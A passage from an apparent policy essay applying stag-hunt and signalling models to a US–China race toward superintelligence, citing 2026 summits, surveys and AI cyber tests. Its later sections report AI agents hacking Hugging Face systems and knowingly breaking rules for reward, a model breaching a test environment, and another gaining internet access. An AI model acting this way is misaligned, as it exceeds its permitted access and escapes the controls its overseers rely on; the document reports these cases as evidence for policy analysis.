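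The model by Roussel and colleagues offers more hope, because misplaced trust does little harm when a state that pauses might still win. With equal rivals, a full winner's advantage and an uncertainty of 0.1, their formulas imply that racing is the safer choice only if a catastrophe is less than about 2.9 times as bad as a safe win is good. If a catastrophe is five times as bad, a state needs only 20% confidence in its rival's restraint to justify pausing.

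### Why states might choose the safer bet

The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten called this kind of safety risk dominance. When two players have the same payoffs, an equilibrium is risk-dominant if each player's action in it is the better choice against a rival who is equally likely to choose either action. If their payoffs differ, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of each player's loss from departing from it alone. In a stag hunt, mutual restraint is therefore risk-dominant when the two players' trust thresholds add up to less than 100%.

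One frightened state can therefore make racing risk-dominant for the pair. At a 20% risk, a state with L at 1 has a threshold of 44%, but a rival with L at 5 has a threshold of 71%. The two thresholds add up to 115%, which is over 100%.

Risk dominance is a special case of p-dominance, which lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare define for any level of confidence. At a 15% risk, mutual restraint is 0.63-dominant, meaning restraint is each state's best choice whenever it is at least 63% sure the other will restrain itself.

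Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to an equilibrium that was better for everyone, even if another was safer, so by their rule two states in any stag hunt would restrain. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, doubted that individual players would reason this way. They imagined a bet that pays you $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet, but costs you $90,000 if the stranger declines. You would both gain if you both accepted, but you would need to be at least 90% sure that the stranger would accept for the bet to be worth taking. Van Damme and Carlsson thought many people would hesitate even if they could talk to the stranger first. Players in experiments often fail to reach the equilibrium that is best for everyone, although the evidence on how closely they follow risk dominance is mixed.

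### How slight uncertainty can start a race

*Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) gives a more surprising argument for the safer bet. In a global game, the players don't know the exact payoffs, and each observes them with its own small error. Van Damme and Carlsson proved that in games with two players and two choices, as these errors shrink toward zero, rational players have to choose the risk-dominant action.

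Suppose two governments each estimate the risk of losing control to within a percentage point, but neither knows the other's estimate.

1. A government that estimates the risk at well below 10% races whatever it expects its rival to do.
2. A government that estimates it at 10.1% would restrain only if it were almost certain of its rival's restraint. But there is close to an even chance that the rival's estimate is below 10%, so it races too.
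3. A government that estimates it at 10.5% can work this out. It knows that a rival with a slightly lower estimate will race, and it also needs near-certainty, so it races.
4. The same reasoning applies at 11%, 12% and so on. It stops at about 18%, where an even chance of the rival's restraint is enough.

Two governments could both put the risk at 17%, both prefer mutual restraint and still race. Neither thinks the risk is below 10%, and neither thinks its rival believes that. But each worries about what its rival thinks it believes, and further steps of this reasoning lead to the possibility of a government that would race whatever its rival did. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, describe this as a "grain of doubt" with large consequences.

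The argument should also work from the other end. If some governments would restrain whatever their rivals did, restraint should become the only rational choice down to 18%. But in the essay's original payoffs, a government would do this only if it was certain of losing control. Van Damme and Carlsson's result depends on players thinking that both extremes are possible. Without Harmony at the top, slight uncertainty rules out restraint below 18% but not racing above it. Harmony would be possible if, for example, the loser's system could also escape control.

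Public information can interrupt the chain. Morris and Shin point out that people who hear a public announcement learn both its content and that others have heard it, which helps explain why financial markets seem to overreact when central bankers state the obvious. If two governments published a joint estimate of 17%, each would know what the other had seen, and restraint would be possible again. Two separate secret estimates might leave both governments racing, even if they were more accurate.

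### How a few hostile governments can spread a race

Governments in a global game are unsure about a danger they share. They may also be unsure about each other's motives, and *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) showed that this second uncertainty can cause a race in a different way.

In their model, two governments decide whether to build new weapons. Each has a private cost of building, which includes political and moral costs as well as money. If neither builds, both get 0. A government that builds always bears its cost, and it gains a small amount, μ, if its rival doesn't build. A government that doesn't build loses a larger amount, d, if its rival does. Any government with a cost below μ is hostile, meaning it builds regardless of what its rival does. The rest are in a stag hunt.

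Suppose costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, μ is 0.05 and d is 1.5. Only 5% of governments are hostile, but a 5% chance of meeting one is enough to make any government with a cost below about 0.12 build as well. Once 12% of governments build, those with costs up to 0.23 build too. The share then rises to 38%, 60%, 92% and finally 100%. Both governments build, although there was a 90% chance that neither was hostile.

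This requires what Baliga and Sjöström call the multiplier condition. For every possible cost c, d times the share of governments with costs below c must be at least c. When the condition holds, a race is the only equilibrium if there are any hostile governments, however few.

The result holds even when restraint is risk-dominant. Two governments that each have a cost of 0.9 would need only 41% confidence in each other to hold back, which makes restraint the safer choice, but they build anyway because each has worked out that the other will. So in the worked example, a risk above 18% doesn't guarantee restraint if the states are unsure enough about each other's motives.

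The chain needs governments at every level of reluctance. If 5% were hostile and all the others had costs above 0.8, the hostile governments would not frighten any others into building. The chain also cannot spread if one side's preferences are common knowledge. It is hard to say which case is closer to the AI race, but outsiders know little about how a small circle of leaders weighs victory against losing control, so a wide spread of possible motives is plausible.

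### What talk can repair

A treaty that nobody can enforce is only talk, and there is good reason to doubt that talk would help. Every government wants its rival to hold back, whatever it plans to do itself, so they might all promise restraint. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued that this makes communication particularly difficult in a stag hunt.

Baliga and Sjöström found a way around the problem. Before choosing, each government in their model sends a message, "dove" or "hawk". The governments fall into three groups:

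- **Normal** governments are reluctant to build. They say "dove" and mean it.
- **Very tough** governments, including all the hostile ones, also say "dove", because they want to build while the other side doesn't.
- **Fairly tough** governments would match whatever their rival did, and care most about knowing what that will be. They say "hawk".

If both say "hawk", neither builds, because each has shown it is willing to match the other's restraint. If only one says "hawk", both build. If both say "dove", normal governments hold back and very tough ones build. Fairly tough governments say "hawk", accepting more races so that they never hold back while the other side builds.

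The message works because it separates the fairly tough governments from the doves. Without it, fear of the few hostile governments spreads through the fairly tough ones to everyone else. Once the fairly tough governments have identified themselves, a normal government that hears "dove" knows its rival is either normal or, rarely, very tough, and the risk is small enough to accept. If hostile governments are rare enough, talk reduces the probability of a race from 100% to almost zero.

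Baliga and Sjöström illustrate the strategies with historical cases. Britain tried to avoid a naval race with Germany in 1912, and Winston Churchill proposed a "naval holiday" for the following year, but Germany took a hard line and the race went on. In 1935 Germany agreed to limit its fleet to 35% of the size of Britain's, though Hitler didn't intend to respect the limit. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and later concluded successful arms control talks with it. These cases fit the model's categories, but almost any negotiation would, so they don't test the model.

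Talk doesn't help in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and it can't solve the problem of faulty warning, in which one side might attack because of a false alarm. A normal government that trusts a rival claiming to be a dove will also sometimes be deceived and lose d. If d is permanent domination by a rival with superintelligence, the government would accept that risk only if hostile governments were very rare.

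### Reassurance that costs something

The political scientist Andrew Kydd studied how a peaceful state can prove its intentions through its actions. Yoder and Haynes (2020) describe his model and report an experimental test of it in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*. In the model, peaceful states have stag hunt preferences and hostile states have Prisoner's Dilemma preferences. Two states play two rounds without knowing each other's type, and the stakes can be smaller or larger in the first round than in the second.

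Peaceful and hostile states suffer equally if a rival exploits them. But a hostile state that restrains itself also gives up the chance to exploit its rival, a chance a peaceful state doesn't want. A peaceful state is therefore always more willing to restrain itself, and at some level of first-round stakes it will take the risk when a hostile state won't. Kydd concluded that two peaceful states can reassure each other however distrustful they are at first.

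Restraint in the first round identifies a state as peaceful only if the stakes of that round are neither too low nor too high. In Yoder and Haynes's version, each side might think there is a one-in-three chance that the other is peaceful. If the first round is then worth 60% of the second, some hostile states restrain in it to set up a bigger betrayal later. At 80% or 100%, only peaceful states restrain. At 200%, restraint is too risky for any state.

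Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, play the game for small sums of money. Cooperating in the first round was a more reliable sign that a player was peaceful when that round's stakes were higher. Fewer than 60% of the players who cooperated at the lowest stakes were peaceful, compared with nearly 85% at the highest. Pairs of peaceful players cooperated most in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate, as Kydd predicted.

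But the players cooperated much less than the model predicts, and their initial trust mattered. When each had a one-in-three chance of being peaceful, pairs of peaceful players failed to cooperate 60% to 80% of the time, even at intermediate stakes. Students playing for a dollar may not behave like heads of government, but the experiment was designed to favour cooperation, so its results are a reason not to rely on signals alone.

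To send a convincing signal in an AI race, a state would have to give up something it would need for domination, such as several months of work on its strongest system. Cancelling a project that was already failing would prove little. In Kydd's model, states survive a betrayal in the first round and go on to play the second. If a few months could decide the AI race, though, a sacrifice large enough to convince a rival might be too large for a peaceful state to risk.

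### More than two racers

If a single defector can spoil an agreement, a state needs enough confidence that all its rivals will show restraint. At a 15% risk, a state with four rivals who choose independently needs about 89% confidence in each to be 63% confident in all four, because 0.89⁴ ≈ 0.63. The next table repeats the calculation for other risks and numbers of rivals. It assumes that misplaced trust does the same harm however many rivals race.

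| Chance of losing control | One rival | Two rivals | Four rivals | Nine rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 63% | 79% | 89% | 95% |
| 20% | 44% | 67% | 82% | 91% |
| 30% | 26% | 51% | 71% | 86% |

Rivals may not choose independently. If three of the four would follow the fourth, the state again needs 63% confidence in one decision. Shared doubts, however, can make cooperation harder. In their stag hunt paper, van Damme and Carlsson extended the global-games argument to groups in which everyone must cooperate to catch the stag. With n hunters, slight uncertainty about the payoffs leads them to cooperate only if the joint trust threshold is below 1/n. For five states that is 20%, which in the worked example requires a risk of about 36% instead of 18%. The required risk is nearer 28% if a state that joins a crowded race has a smaller chance of winning it.

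Van Damme and Carlsson thought the case determines which kind of doubt matters more. Both kinds seem likely in AI, because governments estimate the same danger from much of the same research, but each has its own politics. Experiments also find that group size affects which equilibrium a group reaches. *Group size as selection device* lists several of these experiments, including one on the stag hunt.

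Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, gave three reasons why cooperation is harder among more states. Identifying common interests and negotiating over them takes more work. The group is more likely to include a state that is reckless, badly governed or unable to tell whether others are complying. Punishment is harder to target, because a state that responds to one cheater by racing also harms every state that kept the agreement.

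States can sometimes solve the problem by making a deal with fewer members. Oye noted that this works for trade, where a country can open its market to one partner and not others, but not for an embargo, which one supplier can ruin. A ban on superintelligence is more like an embargo, though only states that could build superintelligence need to join. An essay in Fortune (2026) describes an increasingly crowded field in which Saudi Arabia aims to be the world's third-largest AI market, leading companies in France and Israel concentrate on specialised applications, and India is likely to supply many of the engineers. None of these is a bid for superintelligence, so the number of states that could spoil a ban may still be small.

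### Small steps and sudden leads

Jervis recommended dividing one large bargain into a series of small ones, and thought that wars between satisfied states would be much more common if international politics didn't usually work this way. Smaller stakes alone don't reduce the need for trust. If an agreement is split into ten steps, each with a tenth of the original payoffs, the losses from misplaced trust and misplaced suspicion are both a tenth as large, so the threshold for a single step taken in isolation is still 63%.

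The threshold falls because racing on one step also forfeits the gains from mutual restraint on later steps. At a 15% risk, a state that restrains on the first step while its rival races loses only 0.085, since it sees the breach and races from then on. If it races against a rival that would have kept restraining, it loses 0.05 on that step and 0.135 on each of the nine remaining steps, or about 1.27 in total. The threshold for starting with restraint is therefore 0.085/1.35, or about 6%. If the state needs three steps to notice a breach, the threshold is 19%, which is one reason inspection matters.

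This assumes that the rival either races from the start or shows restraint for as long as the state does. But a rival could show restraint for nine steps and cheat on the tenth. Kydd's model suggests that very small steps are poor tests because a hostile state loses little by passing them. Jervis's advice limits the damage from trusting the wrong rival, but a state that wants to learn about its rival may need steps large enough to cause harm if the rival cheats.

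Repetition can also make cooperation possible in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but only if the players don't know which round will be the last. If they do, each will cheat in that round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. Oye thought this mattered little in international politics, because governments rarely know when their dealings will end. But an AI race might have a recognisable last round, the one in which somebody builds superintelligence. A stag hunt doesn't have this problem, because states that trust each other prefer restraint even in the last round.

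The method would fail if one state could suddenly gain a decisive lead. Oye observed that when attack has the advantage, a state considering a surprise attack is close to playing a one-shot game, because the attack changes what both sides can do afterwards. Setting military budgets is more like a repeated game, because this year's increase leaves next year's choices much the same. If a secret dash to superintelligence could settle the race, as Aschenbrenner fears, it would resemble the surprise attack. A state would risk the full harm of misplaced trust at every step, and because the race would already be over, it could not respond to a breach by racing.

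If a single breach could decide the race, more steps would mean more chances to lose everything. A rival that is 95% likely to keep its word at each of ten steps has only a 60% chance of keeping it at all ten. At a 15% risk, a state that restrained throughout could expect a payoff of −0.88, while one that raced at once could expect −0.54. Small steps therefore have to come early, while no single breach can decide the race, but governments may not be able to tell when that period is ending.

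## Do the rivals believe the risk, and what happens if only one does?

A government decides whether to race based on how dangerous it believes the race to be, which may differ from the actual danger. So far, the two states in the worked example have had the same chance of losing control, or estimates of it that differed only slightly. Roussel and colleagues note that states act on their perception of the danger, but they similarly assume that a catastrophe would be equally bad for both states, and they leave differing beliefs to future work. A stag hunt requires both sides to fear the danger, and American and Chinese leaders talk about it very differently.

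### When only one state is worried

Suppose again that G and L are 1 and H is 9. One state estimates q, the chance that the winner loses control, at 20%, while its rival estimates it at 5%. Each state calculates its payoffs from its own estimate.

| State | CC | DC | DD | CD | Game, by its own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried (20%) | 0 | −1.00 | −1.80 | −2.60 | Stag hunt |
| Sceptical (5%) | 0 | 0.50 | −0.45 | −1.40 | Prisoner's Dilemma |

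The sceptical state does better by racing whatever its rival does, because its 5% estimate of the risk is below the 10% at which racing alone stops being worthwhile. If the worried state knows this, it expects −1.80 from racing and −2.60 from holding back. It therefore races too, even though it thinks the race has a one-in-five chance of ending in catastrophe. Both states race regardless of which is right about the risk, though each would have been better off, by its own estimate, if neither had raced.

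The worried state might not know what its rival believes. If it puts the risk at 20%, it should hold back if it is at least 44% sure that its rival will hold back too. If it holds back because it mistakes a sceptical rival for a worried one, it ends up restraining alone, which is the outcome it likes least.

Persuading the sceptical state would help, but its estimate of the risk would have to rise a long way. At an estimate of 12%, the game is a stag hunt for both states, but the former sceptic would need to be 81% sure that its rival would hold back before doing the same. If the worried state's estimate stays at 20%, mutual restraint becomes risk-dominant, meaning the safer choice for the pair, only when the sceptic's estimate reaches about 16.7%. Two equally worried states would each need an estimate of about 18.2%, so one side's extra fear makes up for very little of the other's doubt.

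The worried state could also pay its rival to hold back, perhaps in trade or technology. The sceptical state values racing alone 0.50 more than mutual restraint, while the worried state values it 1.00 less. A payment between 0.50 and 1.00 would make mutual restraint an equilibrium, provided it stopped as soon as either side raced. But the deal would be fragile, because each side would need to be confident that the other would hold back. If the payment cost the worried state 0.75 and was worth 0.75 to the sceptic, the worried state would need to be 76% confident and the sceptic 79%.

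### Why a government might hide its fear or exaggerate it

A state that hopes for such a payment has a reason to seem less worried than it is. A state in a game of Chicken does too, because a rival that knows the state fears a mutual race can start racing and wait for it to back down. Admitting fear could also mean admitting that the country's own engineers can't control what they are building.

A state can also gain by exaggerating the risk. Every government wants its rival to slow down, and a state that has fallen behind has the most to gain if the leading state pauses. Chinese calls for caution may be sincere, but China would have a reason to make them even if its government thought the danger was small.

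AI companies face the same suspicion. When American laboratory leaders called for a coordinated slowdown in September 2026, Donald Trump and his allies dismissed their concerns as overblown or self-serving, as Garekar (2026) reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. The think tank Chatham House argued in *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) that governments should take Anthropic's warning seriously, but that nobody should use it as a pretext for entrenching American laboratories or escalating the rivalry with Beijing.

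A worried state in a stag hunt gains if its rival knows it is worried, but a sceptic that plans to race alone would also gain from appearing worried. So, as with promises of restraint, actions that require sacrifice are better evidence than words.

### What Washington and Beijing have said and done

Trump rejected an AI slowdown two days after Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had asked the industry for one. He told reporters in Ireland that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). He also said that "negative forces" were predicting things that won't happen (Duster, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026), and that the only guardrail AI needed was "a strong and smart president" (Chitwood, *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart President'*, 2026).

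Trump's remark about winning concerns G and L, and his remark about negative forces amounts to a low estimate of q. Taken at face value, the two remarks put him in the position of the sceptical state.

American policy has been less consistent than the speeches. Earlier in 2026, an order on AI seemed dead after the White House adviser David Sacks and others intervened against it, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI #170*. But Trump issued an order in June, which the legal publication Lawfare describes as calling for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. A government that wants to see models early takes some of their dangers seriously, but it may be worried about hacking and weapons rather than systems that escape control.

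Xi Jinping has repeatedly said that AI must develop under human control, including at his summits with Trump in Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the risks that Anthropic's researchers warned about, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The Chinese government's AI safety framework warns that AI may show a "self-accelerating trend", as Thorbecke (2026) notes in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*

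The Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, went further in November with an essay warning that in an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, systems could develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026) cautions in *Trump on superintelligence* that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view and not as a change of policy, and that it doesn't call for slowing down.

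None of these statements contains a probability. They suggest that Chinese leaders are more worried than Trump, but a government that put the risk at 8% could publish the same warnings and still prefer to race alone.

### The talks of 2026

Trump hosted Xi at the White House on 24 September for their second summit of the year. The summit launched a regular dialogue on AI but left the competition over technology unresolved, according to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026). The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and described its purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits, in a fact sheet quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). The two governments also agreed to open a communication channel for AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to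 CBS News's *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

Some observers compared the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone". But Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, welcomed the dialogue but warned that it must not "drift toward global governance".

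The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules that he thought could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's published record of the meeting is short and adds little, according to jacquesthibs.

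These agreements are poor evidence of what either government believes about losing control of AI. A hotline is useful to a sceptic too, because it lowers the chance of mistaking an accident for an attack. A government can also keep people in charge of military decisions and still build superintelligence as fast as possible. Meanwhile the rivalry continued, with the United States imposing new restrictions on AI chips around the time of the Shenzhen summit. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) identifies these restrictions as one of the strains on the relationship.

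Neither country signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six other countries and ten companies backed on 9 November, according to The Next Web. The Call set no common limits on risk, so a worried government would have given up little by signing. But either government might have stayed out for reasons other than a lack of worry, such as preferring to deal with its rival directly.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

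Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence, and that American talk of a race could lead China to start. They think a race would expose the United States to three dangers.

One risk of a race is defeat, since at most one country can win and it might not be the United States. Another is war. A race would speed up the automation of weapons and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so each side might overestimate its chances in a war. If one country seemed about to gain a decisive lead, its rival might attack first, as states have done before when they feared a shift in power.

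Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt this would happen. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and an attack on data centres might not destroy a rival's programme. Leaders may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make them less likely to start a preventive war but also less careful about losing control. A warning can therefore do harm if it persuades a government that superintelligence would be powerful but not that it would endanger its builder, because the warning then raises L without raising q.

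Loss of control is the third danger, and they think it could be far worse than the others. A race rewards developers who cut corners and makes it harder for the two countries to work together on safety research. Developers who are trying to be responsible will also disagree about what is safe, so the least cautious of them may decide the outcome for everyone.

They also object to Aschenbrenner's plan to build a lead and spend part of it on safety. The plan depends on the United States reaching superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack, and then persuading, intimidating or disarming Beijing at an acceptable cost. It also depends on Washington caring about safety once it is ahead. They see little sign of this in an administration that has announced it will pursue "global AI dominance".

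Rendall and colleagues argue that China isn't racing, for three reasons. Neither China nor the United States has imposed the secrecy and technology controls that surrounded the nuclear arms race. China, at least in public, doesn't talk or act as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. And the story of a race, they argue, comes mostly from American sources, and they quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that it is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have an interest in policies that treat China as a threat. Rendall and colleagues add that the United States hasn't always behaved like a racer either, since it has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips.

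There is evidence on the other side. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, pointed to Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, who announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. The political scientist Graham Allison expects AI to be at the forefront of the fiercest great-power rivalry in history. Zhou Li (2026), in the Chinese essay *From Technological Change to Global Governance*, also describes a fierce competition, with governments, companies and research institutes everywhere investing heavily to win the commanding heights of future development. Zhou adds that the gap between American and Chinese models keeps narrowing. In one ranking of 189 models, Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, came fourth.

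Leaders of Chinese AI labs have also begun to talk openly about AI that improves itself. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu, another Beijing company, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and has the impression that Chinese companies now take human-level AI seriously but not superintelligence.

Much of this evidence concerns companies, and a company's ambitions don't show what its government has decided. The leading Chinese developers also publish their models' weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, which makes little sense if the goal is a decisive military lead. Rendall and colleagues are therefore probably right that no public evidence shows a Chinese state project to reach superintelligence first, although a secret project could easily leave no public evidence.

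The distinction may also matter less than it seems. A government that thinks its companies are only building useful products will estimate that the risk of losing control is close to zero. It will then let them build as fast as they can, just as a government that intended to race would.

Rendall and colleagues recommend that the United States share its safety research, as it shared technology with the Soviet Union for preventing the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No state gains when its rival loses control of its AI, and sharing would also signal a wish to cooperate. But in the worked example, if better methods cut the risk from 12% to 8%, racing alone becomes worthwhile again, and the stag hunt turns back into a Prisoner's Dilemma. Two states that would have raced anyway are better off, since the payoff for mutual racing rises from −1.08 to −0.72, but two that had held back because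 of the danger might now race.

### What laboratories and researchers believe

Since 2024, leaders of the American laboratories have written essays about what could go wrong with AI. Parekh (2026) compared them in *The AI Existential Risk Essays, US vs China* and concluded that Chinese laboratories aren't writing anything similar. A Chinese official looking for warnings from engineers would therefore find that most come from competitors, who have an interest in slowing Chinese companies down.

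In 2023 hundreds of researchers, along with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Someone could sign that whether they put the risk at 1% or 50%, so it doesn't show whether the signatories' estimates were above or below the threshold.

Survey estimates of the risk depend heavily on the question. Median estimates of the risk of human extinction are often around 5%, according to Roussel and colleagues. An earlier survey that asked about "bad" or "extremely bad" outcomes produced a combined figure of 31%. Rendall and colleagues report that in a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, two in five thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. That estimate concerns when such systems might appear, not whether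 people would lose control of them.

In the worked example, a state stops wanting to race alone once the risk reaches 10%. Roussel and colleagues' 15% risk figure draws on surveys in which researchers split almost evenly between estimates above and below 10%. Two governments could therefore each consult reputable experts and end up on opposite sides of that threshold. Most of the evidence from AI agents has appeared since those surveys.

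The American public seems more worried than its president. In polls that Roussel and colleagues cite, 61% of Americans agreed in 2023 that AI poses risks to humanity. In 2025, 64% said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable, though the Future of Life Institute, which ran that poll, campaigns for a ban.

### Have the incidents of 2026 changed anyone's mind?

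In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rendall and colleagues cite OpenAI's report on the incident and an outside investigation by the testing organisation METR as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. Thorbecke also discusses a breach of a test environment by Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and argues that the United States and China should slow down and let companies and researchers share safety information directly.

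How far an incident should move a state's estimate of the risk depends on how much more likely the incident would be if the winner were going to lose control than if it were going to keep it. If the incident would be 2.2 times as likely, a sceptical state that put the risk at 5% would raise its estimate to just past 10%, and a worried state at 20% would move to about 35%. They would still disagree, but both would be in a stag hunt. If the incident would be about 2.6 times as likely, mutual restraint would become the safer choice for the pair. Moderately strong evidence could therefore be enough, if both sides read it the same way.

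The rivals may not both believe the risk, even when they see the same evidence. If an AI agent escapes its controls and engineers catch it, a worried official will focus on the escape, while a sceptical official will count the episode as evidence that safeguards work. Their estimates of the risk would then move further apart. The two governments could reduce this disagreement by running the same tests on their models and agreeing beforehand which results would be alarming. They could share this information through the incident channel, but only if they first agree on what counts as an incident.

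OpenAI reported in November that it had also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. An earlier pause in August covered some of its reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding them. A pause delays a company's work, which makes it more convincing than an essay. But these pauses were short, and a rival could easily take them for repairs.

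Neither the incidents nor the pauses changed official positions on the speed of development. Trump rejected a slowdown in September, after the Hugging Face incident, and still opposed global rules in November. The *Qiushi* essay used stronger language than before, but it didn't call for Chinese companies to slow down either. The incident channel is the clearest change, since it commits both governments to treating AI accidents as a shared problem. The US Congress remained divided and inactive, and Garekar thought significant legislation or global cooperation unlikely before a major incident.

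Roussel and colleagues are more hopeful. They think governments' perception of the danger has risen steadily since 2023, and cite President Biden's executive order that year, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain, and the new AI safety institutes. But Rendall and colleagues note that in early 2025 the Trump administration set out to dismiss all federal employees still on probation, who included most of those working on AI. A government's estimate of the danger can fall after an election without any new evidence about the technology.

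### "Better dead than Red"

A government that believes the danger is real may still run the risk. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". People who used it thought losing to the Soviet Union would be worse than risking nuclear war. Officials in an AI race might reason the same way and tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind.

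In the worked example, the slogan makes no difference to a state that knows what its rival will do, because the state would race against a racing rival anyway, and a rival that has stopped can't defeat it.

The slogan mainly raises the amount of trust a government needs before it will hold back. Suppose a government thinks defeat is worse than losing control, so that L is 10, H is 9 and G is 1. At a risk of 20%, its payoffs are 0 for CC, −1.00 for DC, −5.40 for DD and −9.80 for CD. This is still a stag hunt, but the government would have to be 81% sure its rival would hold back before doing the same, compared with 44% if L were 1. Between two such governments, racing would remain the safer choice until both put the risk at about 42%.

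## Does AI favour attack or defence, and could defensive AI make restraint safer?

The more a government fears losing an AI race, the more it must trust its rival before it will hold back. That fear depends on how much harm a rival with a lead could do to it, which good defences would reduce. Jervis asked how much a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack (the cost question), and whether it is better to strike first or to wait (the first-strike question). With AI, the answers may differ for cyber, biological and nuclear weapons.

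### A cheap attack on a hardened network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network that follows many security best practices. Each AI agent started with a network connection but no password. It had to extract the administrator's stored password data, which would give it control of the research department's Windows computers.

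OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, as Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Progress had been fast. AISI had reported the first model to complete its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network only in April, according to its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

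GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while the network took five months to build. That gap doesn't show that attack has an overwhelming advantage, because the balance depends on what happens when both sides can keep spending, and in this test the defence couldn't respond. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) explains that the network ran automatic protection software but had no security staff or AI defenders. A better test would give defenders the same models and budget as the attackers.

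Other conditions made the attack easier. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards and a Windows feature that protects passwords, and the computers lacked the latest security updates. A mistake in the router's settings let the agents reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. But AISI thought a larger budget or human guidance could have made the attackers stronger. The results show that AI can cheaply break into a well-built network that nobody is watching, but they are weaker evidence about an AI laboratory or a military headquarters defended by experts and AI systems.

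The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model's success rate on hard challenges was 39%, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that neither model solved any challenge in the top category.

Researchers don't agree on what to measure. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that "offense-defense balance" can refer to spending, the extent of the damage or the difficulty of each side's task. An attack that costs $168 is cheap, but it may do little damage if the victim can restore its systems in a day.

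### Why more hacking tools can help attackers first and defenders later

Outside the laboratory, defenders seemed to benefit first. Software makers issued security fixes at record rates over the summer of 2026, and by September nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). By late November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was reporting "a marked rise" in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were exploiting weaknesses that defenders already knew about.

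Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, thinks attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can. An attacker's AI agent can tell whether it has succeeded, because the break-in either works or doesn't. A defender rarely gets such a clear signal, and a mistaken repair can shut down the system it was meant to protect. A person therefore has to approve each step, which slows the defence.

This may not last. In the 2019 article *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe model ground invasions and attacks on software. In their models, extra investment by both sides helps the attacker when both spend little, but the defender once both spend a lot. AI makes skilled work cheaper, so it could have much the same effect as a large increase in both sides' budgets.

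For example, suppose a program has 100 security flaws, and the attacker and the defender independently find the same share of them. The attacker can use any flaw it has found that the defender hasn't fixed.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if the defender fixes all it finds | Usable flaws if it fixes half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
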